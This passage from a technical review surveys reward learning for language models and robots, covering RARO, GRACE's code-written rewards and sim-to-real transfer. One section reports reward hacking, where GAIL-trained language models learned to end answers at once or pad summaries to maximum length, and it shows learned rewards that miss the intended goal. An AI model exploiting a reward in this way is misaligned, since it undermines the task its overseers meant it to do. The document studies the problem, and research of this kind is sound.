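RARO's lead over fine-tuning comes partly from the learned reward and partly from practising and reasoning before answering. A closer comparison is a method that also practises reasoning, but gets a higher reward when its reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable. On DeepMath with the largest model, this method scored 49.3%, 7 points above fine-tuning and 8 below RARO, so the critic probably accounts for about half of RARO's lead there. On Countdown, the same method scored only 2.2%.

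RARO's critic was also useful after training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model produced 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, without an expert answer to compare them with. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The result is better evidence of a reusable judgement than exists for most adversarial methods, but it doesn't show that the frozen critic could train a new policy.

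In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) inferred separate reward models from demonstrations of safe responses in seven categories of harm. They then trained language models on these rewards, adjusted for the difficulty of each task. They report that this produced safer responses than competing methods did, without making the models less useful.

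### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as a Python program, which is easier to inspect than a neural network. The language model receives states from expert and random trajectories and writes several candidate programs. GRACE scores each candidate with AIRL's classification loss, gives the language model the states that the program handles badly, and prompts it for a revision. It keeps the best programs and repeats the process. On the MuJoCo tasks, it also adds trajectories from a policy trained on the current reward to the non-expert examples.

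Recovering a reward for one MuJoCo task took about 2,000 calls to the language model. These are the average returns over five runs:

| Task | Training on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
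| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did well on Ant but lost to both adversarial methods on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. GRACE's code can also be readable without making the goal clear. For example, the Hopper program rewards negative values of features 0 and 1 and positive values of feature 5, with comments noting that these are typical of the expert. This describes how the expert's states differ from the learner's, but a reader has to look up what the features mean.

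The phone tasks suit code better. Sapora and colleagues used 12 recordings of people setting a timer and eight for each of two stopwatch tasks. The reward program for the timer task gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the right digits in order and 100 for the exact time, even if the timer isn't running. It also assumes one minute if the instruction contains no time. A person can check these choices by reading the program. On recorded screens, the rewards perfectly separated successful from unsuccessful states, but many of the unsuccessful ones came from different apps, such as the calculator, and so were easy to tell apart. Sapora and colleagues then used the rewards to train agents on three tasks in the phone's clock app.

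Perfect separation didn't guarantee that a reward captured the right goal. In a simple grid world where two doors had to be opened in a set order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. The language model's prior knowledge helps it choose among the rewards that fit, but that knowledge may include the benchmarks themselves. To test this, Sapora and colleagues designed three new grid-world tasks. Agents trained on the true reward hardly ever succeeded at two of them. On the third, they succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 35% for agents trained on GRACE's reward.

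### Which lessons from simulated robots held

The warning about rewards that lengthen or shorten episodes applies strongly to text, because a language model can end its answer at any point. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that models trained with GAIL could learn to stop immediately when rewards were negative. When rewards were positive, the models often wrote summaries of the maximum length, and summary quality fell. Adding the fine-tuning loss reduced the problem.

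Adversarial training also remained fragile. Wulfmeier and colleagues had great difficulty stabilising GAIL on one family of language models. RARO depended on several stabilising techniques. Without its store of past answers, its accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning.

Success with large amounts of simulated practice didn't carry over to real robot arms. Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned simulated arm tasks quickly but never completed a task in Han and colleagues' experiments, even with an added image encoder. They report roughly ten actions per second for pushing, so 40 minutes allows at most 24,000 actions, while GAIL's original experiments typically used 25 million.

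In simulation, regularised cloning can nearly match an expert from a single demonstration, but this result depended on nearly identical starting states. It did not hold on a real robot arm, where the block started in a different place in each episode. There, cloning from ten demonstrations succeeded at picking and placing the block only 12% of the time.
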